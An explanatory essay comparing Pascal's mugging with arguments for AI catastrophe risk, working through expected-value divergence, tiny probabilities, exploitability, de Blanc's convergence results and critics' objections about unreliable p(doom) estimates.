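# How arguments about AI catastrophe differ from Pascal's mugging

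## Pascal's mugging, the AI risk argument and how to compare them

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and either promises an enormous reward for paying or threatens enormous harm for refusing. He is almost certainly lying. But if the reward or threat is big enough, even a minute chance that he is honest seems to make paying the better choice under decision theory's standard rule. Most people who hear the story think paying is the wrong answer, but they disagree about where the reasoning fails.

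Critics of work on AI risk use the story as an objection. People who fear that advanced AI could kill billions, or everyone, argue that society should put far more effort into preventing it. The critics reply that the mugger's argument also combines a huge stake, a probability nobody can check and a request for resources now. Whether they are right depends on which features make the mugger's argument a bad one, and on whether the argument about AI shares them.

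### Two muggers

In Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person should live as a Christian because the reward in heaven would be infinite if God exists. Two familiar objections are that many possible gods offer infinite rewards for incompatible beliefs, and that infinities are hard to weigh against each other. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) proposed a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he is refused. That number is finite, but the known universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write it out.

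Yudkowsky, an early voice in the debate on AI risk, was mainly concerned with how a machine would handle the mugging. He imagined an AI that assigns lower probabilities to hypotheses whose shortest full descriptions are longer. The stranger's claim gets a very low probability because a full description has to include a universe that runs ours as a simulation, an operator there who is in contact with the stranger, and so on. But the probability is nowhere near as small as 3^^^^3 is large. A program that followed the rule would therefore let the threat override everything else in its calculations, although a person would laugh it off. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

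In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the story into a three-page dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to return double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the contents. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, which would be worth accepting at that probability. Pascal reasonably replies that one in a thousand was his estimate for a return of 100 livres. His estimate for 20,000 livres would be much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

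The mugger gets around this reply by claiming magical powers, so that nothing limits what he can give. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to deliver on any promise he might make that night, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal can't lower his estimate in response, because he has already committed to a figure that covers every possible promise. He admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

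### What goes into the sum

Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is a credence, which is how probable a person thinks a claim is. It need not come from any record of past cases.

The rule that he follows tells him to pick the act with the highest expected value. To find the expected value of an act, he takes each outcome it might have, multiplies the value of that outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. The wallet holds 10 livres, which Pascal values at one happy day, and one happy day is the unit of the whole sum. If he refuses, he gains and loses nothing, so refusing is worth 0. If he pays, he certainly loses one unit, and he has one chance in 10^16 (10 quadrillion) of gaining 10^18 units (1,000 quadrillion):

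(10^18 × 1/10^16) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99

This is the surplus of "nearly 100" units that the mugger offers Pascal. The mugger first mentions 10 quadrillion days, which would have given a surplus of exactly zero, and then raises the offer a hundredfold. The calculation also depends on Pascal's values. He thinks that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit on their total value as more are added. He is not averse to risk and values distant days as much as near ones, though the mugger remarks that his argument could probably work without those two assumptions.

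A prior is the credence someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The mugger offers his word as evidence, along with his pale face and black clothes, which he describes as telltale signs of an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. How far this should move Pascal depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Pascal's prior is one in 100 quadrillion, and a real Operator would be ten times as likely as a swindler to talk and dress like this. Because the prior is so small, Pascal can simply multiply it by ten to get his new credence, one in 10 quadrillion. Even ten is generous, since swindlers have every reason to say what this man says, and the true ratio may be close to one.

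Strong evidence is not rare, however. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of someone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results. That exact sequence had a prior of about one in a million. The person is still right to believe it came up, because the flips they saw are more than a million times as probable if it did as if it didn't. By the same arithmetic, about 53 flips' worth of evidence would bring Pascal to roughly even odds on the mugger's powers. Evidence can therefore overcome a very low prior, but the mugger has none strong enough to do so.

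### Three problems in one story

Something has gone wrong when Pascal pays, but there are at least three candidates for what it is.

Yudkowsky thought the main problem was divergence. Possible payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the expected-value sum never settles on a finite number. He conceded in *Pascal's Muggle* that his first post had failed to make this clear. The problem arises even without a mugger, whenever someone tries to add up every conceivable result of an act, such as buying a loaf of bread. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's dialogue doesn't raise this problem because the 10^18 days on offer are too few. He would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of being able to deliver them, and at those odds the deal is a loss.

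In Bostrom's story, Pascal's expected-value sum converges, at 99, yet he still seems to have made a terrible bargain. This is the tiny-probability problem, in which someone gives up a sure, modest good for a minute chance of a vast one. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, notes that a 10^-20 chance of getting 10^40 has the same expected value as 10^20 for certain, but that treating them as equivalent in an actual decision is counter-intuitive. The problem arises even when nobody is lying, since an honest lottery machine could offer the same gamble.

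The reasoner can also be exploited, because anyone can extract payment with words alone, and can do so repeatedly. Yudkowsky touched on this problem in 2007, when he wondered whether his reluctance to pay was an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make". *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, by the programmer Bram Cohen, focuses on it. Cohen's mugger is an alien who asks for $20 to repair a spaceship and promises to return with untold riches. Cohen argues that if a whole planet fell for this, its productivity would collapse as everything went to con artists claiming to be aliens. The problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A con artist whose story sounds 5% likely could make a lot of money from someone who pays whenever the expected value is positive.

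Because the problems are separate, solving one may not solve another. If there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be, the sum converges, which solves the divergence problem, but Pascal would still pay if the limit were above 10^18 happy days. A firm policy of never paying strangers stops the con artists, but it doesn't help a reasoner who thinks of the magicians on their own.

People who call something a Pascal's mugging often don't say which of these they mean, and some mean none of them. Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that the phrase had been "completely bastardized". He said people were using it for the feeling of being mugged that some of them get from any high-stakes charitable appeal, whether or not its probability is supposed to be low, and this made him regret coining the term. In *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, XiXiDu (2014) presented some cases to users of LessWrong,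 a forum on rationality and AI. The most popular reply was that none of them qualified as stated, and that people who used the name for anything very improbable and very high-impact were missing the point.

Yudkowsky is right that large stakes alone do not make a mugging, but the wider usage also covers real problems. One is giving up something certain for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, which is a problem even when the expected-value sum converges. Another is that anyone can manipulate you by naming a big number. The word "Pascalian" is useful in a narrower sense, for a choice whose justification rests on a tiny probability multiplied by a vast payoff.

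### The argument about AI

The simplest form of the AI risk argument has two premises, that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe and that effort now can lower the chance that it does. If the harm is great enough and the effort lowers the chance by enough, the effort is worth making.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Y Chappell offers what he describes as an ultra-minimal case. He argues that artificial superintelligence is only a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade off, he says, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. He concludes that with this much uncertainty and this much at stake, caution and research are warranted. One reader objected that any particular decade has only a very small prior probability of being the one in which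 superintelligence arrives, so the reasonable default is that it won't come soon. This is a dispute about facts and priors. The word "mugging" tends to blur the difference between thinking the risk is negligible and thinking that people should ignore it even though it isn't. Chappell complains that he often can't tell which of these views other philosophers hold when they dismiss AI risk.

The argument involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the baseline risk, often called p(doom), which is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if the decision-maker does nothing. The other is the difference-making probability, which is the probability that a given act turns a catastrophe into a safe outcome. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that only the difference-making probability determines whether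 a choice is a mugging. He is surely right about the logic, since the expected value of paying depends on what paying changes. If nobody can prevent a disaster, there is no reason to spend money on trying, however likely the disaster is.

The difference-making probability an act needs depends on whose lives count. The present-lives version counts only people alive now or soon, about eight billion. An act with one chance in eight million of averting human extinction then saves 1,000 lives in expectation. The long-future version also counts everyone who could live if humanity survives. Ozy Brennan, in Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, works with septillions of future beings. With a single septillion (10^24), an act needs only one chance in a sextillion (10^21) to save the same 1,000 lives in expectation, which is a smaller chance than Pascal gives the mugger. An effort with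 poor enough odds therefore stops being worthwhile on the present-lives version, but this hardly ever happens on the long-future version.

Brennan thinks it is silly to justify AI safety work by one-in-a-sextillion chances, and equally silly to dismiss the work as if everyone justified it that way. When Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade, they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and none gave a number like one in a sextillion. Those are baseline risks, so they don't settle the matter by Thornley's standard, but they do show that these people aren't relying on the size of the future to make a tiny chance of disaster matter.

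It also matters who the argument is addressed to. A government deciding whether to fund research or regulate laboratories can hope to change the risk noticeably, while one person choosing a career or a donation can expect to change it far less. A critic who calls the argument a Pascal's mugging may therefore have a point about the individual but be wrong about the government.

### The charge at full strength

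Some critics who invoke Pascal mainly think that the danger isn't real. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Cory Doctorow says he does not believe that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so, and that worrying about intelligent AI is a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst. Someone who believes this can reject the AI risk argument on factual grounds, without comparing it to Pascal's.

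In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) raise an objection that is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the danger turned out to be real. They argue that people can estimate a risk from past cases or deduce it from a theory they trust, but that human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory. People therefore have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary by orders of magnitude. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) likewise says that experts rely on best guesses because they lack empirical evidence, though he allows that these guesses may be the best evidence there is.

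Narayanan and Kapoor then consider what happens when such a guess is used in an expected-value calculation. If extinction counts as unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, then preventing it is always everybody's top priority, whatever the estimate. They liken this to Pascal's wager. Their case does not depend on counting future people, though. Even if only the billions of people now alive count, a 1% risk already seems to justify multiplying government spending by orders of magnitude and considering drastic measures such as a halt to AI development. Governments would then be making some of their largest decisions on the basis of a number that nobody can back up. Pascal loses his wallet in much the same way. Once the mugger's promise is big enough, it hardly matters what credence Pascal reports, provided that he reports one and sticks to it.

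Replying that one's own p(doom) is 10% doesn't answer this objection, because the dispute is over whether that 10% is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what people would do if they announced an 80% probability that aliens will land within ten years. People would ask to see the evidence, and they wouldn't be reassured to hear that 80% is not a small number. Of the three problems, this is closest to exploitation, because anyone can supply a probability if it needs no backing.

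An estimate can be unreliable without being too high. As a reader commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, which is a reasonable way to act under ignorance if such policies are enough. But both sides face the problem that nobody is this agnostic about the mugger. Nobody argues that because his powers are hard to estimate, the probability that he has them might as well be 5%. Something about his case justifies assigning an extremely low probability, and both sides need to establish whether the same is true of the AI case.

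### The swap test

We can compare the two cases with a swap test, in which we move a feature from one case into the other and see whether the right decision changes. For example, pilots train repeatedly for engine failure and brief for emergencies before each flight. Lewis estimates that engine failure leads to a fatal crash on at most one in a million flights, and a pilot who skipped a briefing would very probably complete the flight safely. Still, he suspects that most people admire the diligent pilot and don't regard her as a victim of Pascal's mugging.

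If engine failure brought down only one flight in 10 quadrillion, the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise, ten million flights a year would lead to one crash in a billion years. The airline should then spend its training hours on something other than engine failure. The size of the probability therefore affects which decision is right.

Now suppose the probability is again the real one but, like the mugger, the person urging the training stands to gain, because he sells flight simulators and profits from every hour pilots spend in them. The training is still worth having, because the accident records support it. But if the airline had no such records and only his word for the danger, it would be right to hesitate.

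Changing the motive made no difference on its own, but it mattered a good deal once the records were gone. Changing features one at a time can therefore miss an effect that appears only in combination. The test also relies on people agreeing about the altered case. If they don't, it shows where they disagree but can't resolve the disagreement.

We can test several features of the mugging in this way: the size of the stakes, the prior probability, the person who makes the claim, the mechanism he describes, the people who estimate the odds, the evidence, and the effect of paying. A difference in any of them may resolve one of the three problems without resolving the others. Suppose the baseline risk from AI really is 10% and a government could halve it. The government's choice is then no more Pascalian than buying flood defences. But this doesn't show that one donor's contribution has more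 than a minute chance of averting the catastrophe, or explain how the government should tell a sound estimate of 10% from one that somebody made up to win a grant. It also doesn't solve the divergence problem that Yudkowsky left open, because that problem doesn't depend on any facts about AI.

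## Whether the stakes can outgrow the probability

The divergence problem arises when payoffs can grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Whether the argument about AI has the same problem depends on how large its stakes can get and who sets them.

### How a short claim names a huge number

We can measure how complicated a hypothesis is by writing it as a computer program and counting the bits in the shortest version. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations deserve more belief, gives a hypothesis of K bits a prior probability of roughly 2^-K, so each extra bit halves the prior. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million, and a 100-bit hypothesis at about one in 10^30.

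As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007, this rule counts only the length of the program. It ignores how long the program runs and how much memory it uses, so a short program can describe a gigantic universe at very little cost in prior probability. He used a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth to show how little. A single arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation:

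3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only four 3s is a number with about 3.6 trillion digits. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, repeats the three-arrow operation. But a programmer can define all of these numbers in a few lines, and adding an arrow hardly lengthens the program.

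In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky works through two smaller offers. In the first, a man who claims to run our world as a simulation offers to save a googol lives (10^100) for five dollars. Suppose that a full description of this hypothesis takes at least 332 bits. At 332 bits, its prior probability is 2^-332, or about 10^-100, so the expected number of lives saved is about one. Each further bit halves that number. At 400 bits it is about 4 × 10^-21, and the listener should keep the five dollars.

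In the second offer, the man promises a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For the prior to offset that, the description would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But the claim is barely longer than before. If the new number adds 20 bits, taking the description from 400 to 420, the prior falls a millionfold, from about 10^-120 to about 10^-126, while the payoff rises from 10^100 to 10^(10^100). The expected number of lives is then 10^(10^100 − 126), and 126 is negligible next to a googol.

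A prior of 2^-K shrinks exponentially as K grows, so it can offset a payoff built with one exponentiation, such as 10^100. A payoff can outgrow the prior only if it uses at least two exponentiations, one on top of the other.

### Why the sum never settles

A reasoner who considers every possible hypothesis will encounter stakes as large as the googolplex even if no mugger mentions them. Considering every hypothesis doesn't cause the same trouble for predictions, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1. As the hypotheses get longer and their weights shrink, they add less and less to the forecast. But utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, may have no upper limit. If so, longer hypotheses can contribute more to expected utility than shorter ones, and the sum may not settle on a finite number, since that requires its terms to shrink towards zero.

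*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that penalising complexity more harshly, with a prior that falls much faster than 2^-K, won't stop the stakes from outgrowing the probability if a computer could calculate the penalty. The proof concerns an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities can be arbitrarily small, provided that a program could calculate a positive lower bound for each.

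The proof starts from a list of all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, a programmer could use it to write a program that finds its own place n in the list and outputs a number larger than B(n), which contradicts the definition of B.

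De Blanc then turns these record-setting programs into hypotheses about the world. For each n, he constructs a hypothesis that agrees with all the agent's observations and gives the act being considered a utility, good or bad, at least as large as B(n). The hypothesis may be very improbable, but a program can calculate a lower bound on its probability, and therefore how large a payoff would make up for that improbability. B exceeds the required payoff infinitely often. Each time it does, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a finite number. De Blanc concludes that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

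*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that interacts repeatedly with its surroundings and chooses between policies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever happens. If utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, whether the policy involves paying muggers, refusing them, or avoiding them. The problem therefore comes from the reasoner's values and hypotheses, and exists even without a mugger.

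De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, and thinks that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility could depend on something besides its own perceptions. He assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, but admits that this is questionable, since it is like caring about how you perceive your family instead of about your family. Yudkowsky had already considered penalizing hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute. He called this a hack that solves the problem, but doubted that it was true. A universe in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop would take less memory than the one astronomers describe, but that is no reason to believe we live in it.

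Each of these repairs has a drawback. With a bounded utility function, for instance, saving another billion lives must at some point add almost nothing to the value of the outcome, which many people who care about the number of lives would find hard to accept.

### A promise fitted to the listener's doubt

The sum in Bostrom's dialogue converges, so his mugger instead has to name the payoff after hearing Pascal's credence. If the credence is p and the wallet is worth one unit, any promise above 1/p units makes the deal look good, so the mugger can offset a lower credence with a larger promise. Had Pascal said one in 10^30 instead of one in 10^16, a promise of 10^32 days would have given him the same expected surplus of 99.

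A credence of zero would protect Pascal, but then no evidence could ever persuade him. He would also be protected if his credence fell at least as fast as the promise grew. He reasoned roughly this way when he doubted that the man had 20,000 livres, but stopped when he agreed to a single probability for every promise. A leverage penalty, which reduces a claim's prior in proportion to the number of people it says one person can affect, would restore this protection if someone could justify it.

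When the AI argument counts only people now alive, doubt about the probability reduces the expected benefit, as it should. Suppose an advocate thinks a treaty has one chance in a hundred of preventing human extinction, and a sceptic thinks it has one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, the advocate expects the treaty to save 80 million lives, and the sceptic expects it to save 0.008. The advocate can dispute the sceptic's probability but can't make up for it by claiming that more lives are at stake.

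The swap test suggests that this difference matters. If advocates could add a few zeros to their figure for the world's population whenever anybody expressed doubt, nobody should take their calculations seriously. Conversely, if the mugger has to put his offer of 10^18 days in writing before asking Pascal for anything, Pascal can consider how likely that particular promise is. He keeps his wallet if he gives it less than one chance in 10^18, as Yudkowsky would.

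Advocates can make one move that resembles the mugger's. They can begin with the people now alive and, when a critic says the odds of making a difference are too small, add all future generations, which raises the stakes by many orders of magnitude in direct response to the doubt. This is fine if the advocate cared about future people all along, but a critic is entitled to ask at the start whose lives will count. A critic should also ask the advocate to put a number on the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that extinction becomes everybody's top priority whatever its probability. Their complaint is strongest against people who call the loss unfathomable, since an unfathomable loss can outweigh any estimate of the probability, however low.

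An offer can be suspect even when its payoff is fixed in advance. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, the philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek describes a shifty man who promises, in return for pocket change, to save a quadrillion people in an alternate dimension with a magic spell. The man names his payoff at once, without asking how likely Kaczmarek thinks it is, and Kaczmarek would still back away. But he would take a bet with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children and promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so neither the size of the payoff nor the order of the bargaining can explain why he treats them differently. He explains the difference by arguing that snow in Los Angeles fits our best understanding of the world and magic doesn't.

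### How much is at stake with AI

Eight billion people are alive now. The number who could live in the future depends on what our descendants manage to do, and Bostrom has published estimates of it that differ by more than 40 orders of magnitude.

Bostrom's lowest figure, 10^16 future lives, assumes that people never leave the Earth and that the planet supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century. His highest figure assumes that they settle as much of space as they can reach and use the energy of the stars to run computers. His 2014 book on advanced AI, *Superintelligence*, has a calculation of this kind. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of an online reading guide to the book, gives the result as at least about 10^85 computational operations, equivalent to 10^58 emulated human lives at about 10^27 operations each. An emulated life is one that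 a computer runs by simulating a brain in detail. Bostrom gave a figure between these two, 10^52, in 2013.

The larger figures assume that emulated people are possible, that their lives would be worth living, and that no other civilisation claims the stars first. But the figures do have a physical basis. Nothing travels faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so most galaxies will move permanently out of reach before any spacecraft from Earth could arrive. That limits how much matter and energy our descendants can ever use. Bostrom treats 10^58 as a lower bound, because computers might do more with the same energy once the universe has cooled. Even if that multiplied the number by 10^30, the total would be 10^88, which is less than a googol (10^100).

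Yudkowsky calls stakes of this size "small large numbers". In *Pascal's Muggle* he says that ordinary hypotheses about the physical universe, which has about 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes, should not lead to the problem he had in mind when he invented the mugging. The arithmetic supports him. The middle column of the table shows how many bits of complexity would reduce each stake to about one expected life. The last column shows the expected number of lives saved by an act with a 10^-16 probability of making a difference, which is Pascal's credence in the mugger.

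| Lives at stake | Bits that offset them | Expected lives saved at 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (alive now) | 33 | 0.0000008 |
| 10^16 (future lives on Earth) | 53 | 1 |
| 10^52 (Bostrom's 2013 figure) | 173 | 10^36 |
| 10^58 (emulated lives) | 193 | 10^42 |
| A googol | 332 | 10^84 |
| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 | 10^(10^100 − 16) |

Every figure in the first four rows is finite, and a hypothesis of modest length is enough to offset it. The AI argument therefore doesn't have the divergence problem in either version, as long as its stakes stay within known physics.

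If the argument counts only people alive today, an act with one chance in 10^16 of preventing extinction saves less than a millionth of a life in expectation, and nobody should give up much for it. If it also counts future people, with 10^52 lives at stake, the same act saves 10^36 lives in expectation. That is 10^25 times the number of people who have ever lived, which is about a hundred billion. A person who accepts this calculation should give up almost anything for that one chance in 10^16.

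Yudkowsky answers that nobody needs to act on such chances. He thinks people living just before machines overtake human intelligence should expect to find plenty of opportunities to affect enormous numbers of people with a reasonable probability of success, and that these will always be better than the remote ones. He may be right, but this is a claim about which opportunities exist, and people have to check it case by case. It doesn't help somebody whose options all have tiny chances of success, and it doesn't change what that person should do according to the long-future sum.

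The limit on the stakes also depends on our physics being right. *Pascal's Muggle* includes a story in which a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy, match all the observations, and imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Her colleague refuses to believe the equations, however good the evidence, because he thinks it too improbable that anyone now alive could affect so many lives. Yudkowsky presents the refusal as absurd, and surely it is. But if evidence could convince us of such equations, we should already give them some small probability. Multiplying a googolplex by any nonzero probability we would realistically assign hardly reduces it, so the divergence problem returns.

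The problem returns for every decision, however. If a googolplex lives might depend on AI policy, they might also depend on tax policy or on what someone eats for breakfast, and de Blanc's theorem covers all of these equally. Restricting the set of hypotheses is one of de Blanc's ways to avoid the problem, and an advocate who stays within known physics is doing this, as is everyone else who weighs costs against benefits.

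Kaczmarek defends this restriction by arguing that a rational person may ignore outlandish outcomes, which could happen only if a picture of the world that the person scarcely believes were true. Magic in an alternate dimension is outlandish in this sense, but snow in Los Angeles isn't, however unlikely it may be. He admits that his principle can permit a plainly worse choice. If one of two equally outlandish bets pays twice as much as the other, a person may ignore the larger payoff, count the smaller one, and so choose the worse bet. He says one way to avoid this is to forbid people to act on outlandish hopes at all, though he leans towards letting them take the chance.

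Kaczmarek thinks our understanding of the world limits what any one person can realistically do. A mugger who keeps raising his offer will eventually have to claim something fantastic, and from then on the listener may ignore him. But the realistic limit is very high, so this doesn't protect people well.

### A mugger who stays within known physics

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020), the philosopher Dylan Balfour shows that a mugger doesn't need magic to make his case. His dialogue takes place in a present-day pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. This Pascal reasons as his ancestor did, and gives the welfare of people in the distant future the same weight as anyone else's. The stranger hands him published research on the future of humanity, and Pascal checks it online. He agrees that ten quadrillion people (10^16) could yet live on Earth, and that nearly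 all of them would have lives worth living.

The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. Pascal gives this one chance in a billion. The brewery that makes the beer also runs a vaccine laboratory, the stranger continues, and it needs another £2 to stop the electricity company cutting it off. Pascal thinks that even if the plague is real, there is only one chance in a million that his £2 will make the difference. The two together give one chance in 10^15:

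10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 expected lives

Pascal objects that even if he stops the plague, humanity will probably die out early from some other cause, and he puts the chance of that at 99%. The stranger accepts this and divides the benefit by a hundred. This understates the benefit, because it leaves out everyone who would live before humanity died out from another cause. The result is still a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is 2,000 days for the price of a pint, and Pascal agrees to pay.

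This mugger uses neither of the devices described earlier. His number is far too small to make any sum diverge, and Pascal knows it before he gives a credence. The argument still depends on several assumptions, and the swap test can show which of them matter.

The argument certainly depends on future people. If we count only the eight billion people alive today instead of 10^16, the pint saves eight millionths of a life. That is £250,000 per life, and Pascal could do more good by spending his money elsewhere. Counting the future population makes the pint look like a bargain, at 20p a life before Pascal's objection and £20 after it.

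It also needs Pascal's credence to be no lower than he says. Suppose he reconsiders and gives the whole story one chance in 10^20. The pint is then worth two days of somebody's life, or about half an hour once his objection is taken into account, and he might reasonably decline. Bostrom's Pascal could never have escaped this way, because the mugger would have promised more. Balfour's mugger could try something similar by adding in the stars, and with 10^58 lives at stake he would easily win again. But even if the mugger keeps to the Earth, Pascal's decision depends on whether the story deserves one chance in 10^15 or one in 10^20, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell the difference by thinking about it.

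Finally, buying the pint has to make extinction less likely on balance. Pascal raises this question after the stranger warns him that he will now be mugged at every waking moment for the sake of humanity's future. Every act has some remote connection with extinction. If Pascal drives to one grocery shop, he passes a diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's orange packaging makes customers slightly more aggressive, and one of them might be a future leader. He suggests that such stories cancel out, which would leave him free to choose the better shop.

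The mugger replies that being able to tell a story about each shop doesn't make the stories equally likely. With 10^16 lives at stake, a difference in probability of one in 10^15 is worth ten lives. Balfour is right that the risks are very unlikely to match exactly. But the mugger never tells Pascal which shop is safer, and a tiny difference in an unknown direction gives him no reason to prefer either. This reply doesn't work for the pint, because there the stranger has given Pascal a reason, however feeble, to think that paying helps, and nobody has given him an equal reason to think that it does harm.

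The example can be changed so that an AI catastrophe replaces the plague, and a donation with one chance in 10^15 of preventing it replaces the pint. The stakes, the probability and the sum are unchanged, so the long-future version supports the donation for the same reason it supported the pint. The critics' comparison is fair at odds like these, even though everything in the example is physically possible.

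People who work to prevent extinction don't generally claim to be in that position. Daniel Kokotajlo (2018) writes in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the probability of success were one in a quadrillion, the probability in Balfour's pub. He thinks it is equally naive to say that people who work for the long-term future are victims of Pascal's mugging. He argues that most principles that would rule out their projects would also rule out wearing a seatbelt, voting or making nuclear reactors safer.

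His defence works only if the probabilities are comparable to those of seatbelts and reactors. If they are, the case for acting depends little on the enormous future population. A government programme with one chance in a thousand of preventing extinction would save, in expectation, eight million of the people now alive, which would be enough to justify paying for it without counting the next billion years.

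## Whether a claim of vast influence counts against itself

Pascal lost his wallet because he assigned the same probability to every promise the mugger might make, however large. Several philosophers and bloggers think he should have assigned lower probabilities to larger promises. If they are right, it may also be less likely that the fate of all future generations depends on what we do about AI, because that claim involves such vast influence.

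### Bigger promises, smaller chances

Peter Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game. You name a number n, I name a number m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Nobody should agree to go first, since I can always win by naming a larger number. Pascal goes first when he states a credence of 1/n, and the mugger then promises him m days. Baumann answers that Pascal has no single probability to state, because a man is less likely to keep a larger promise. He notes that Bostrom's Pascal says this himself when he doubts that he would ever see 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object.

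But the probability has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. If each doubling of the promise cuts the chance of delivery by only a third, the expected payoff still rises by a third each time, and the mugger can keep doubling. A steep fall makes more sense for money than for magic, because few people carry a fortune. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, objects that the mugger would use the same powers to keep any promise, so what matters is whether he has them. Baumann could reply that a real magician might be less willing to give away 10^18 days than ten. That seems plausible, but it's hard to see why his willingness would fall in proportion.

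Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who insists on a falling probability. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

This probability is about one in a billion for a single day, and the expected gain stays below a millionth of a day however many days, x, the mugger promises. The mugger then says his boss has arranged that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise Pascal x days each. Pascal gives this story one chance in 10^18. But if the mugger promises 100 days, there would be 2^100 colleagues, and even after dividing by 10^18, Pascal can expect about 115,000 days. He can escape by putting 2^x into the denominator of his formula, but when the mugger asks what justifies the change, Pascal admits that his only reason is to keep the sum finite.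 Hiller and Hasan prefer a different reply, modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager.

Claims about the size of the future become less credible as the claimed size grows. Bostrom's figure of 10^58 future lives needs more assumptions than his figure of 10^16, so we should be less confident in it. But the expected number of lives would stay the same only if we gave the extra assumptions a one in 10^42 chance of being true, and nothing in Baumann's argument supports a probability that low.

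His argument has even less effect on the baseline risk. AI is less likely to kill all eight billion people than to kill at least one billion, because the second possibility includes the first. How much less likely depends on how such a catastrophe would unfold, and there is no reason to expect a factor of eight.

### Why few people can decide the fate of many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for credence to fall in proportion to the number of people supposedly affected, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose a world has a million people, and each person's fate is decided by only one person. At most 1,000 people can each decide the fates of 1,000 others, because together they would account for the whole million. Someone picked at random therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. In general, the chance of deciding the fates of X people is at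 most 1/X.

Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility. Up to ten people may be responsible for an event, and up to ten events may determine one person's fate, so as many as 100 people can help decide what happens to each person. The limit then rises to 100/X, which is still negligible when a mugger promises to save a googolplex people.

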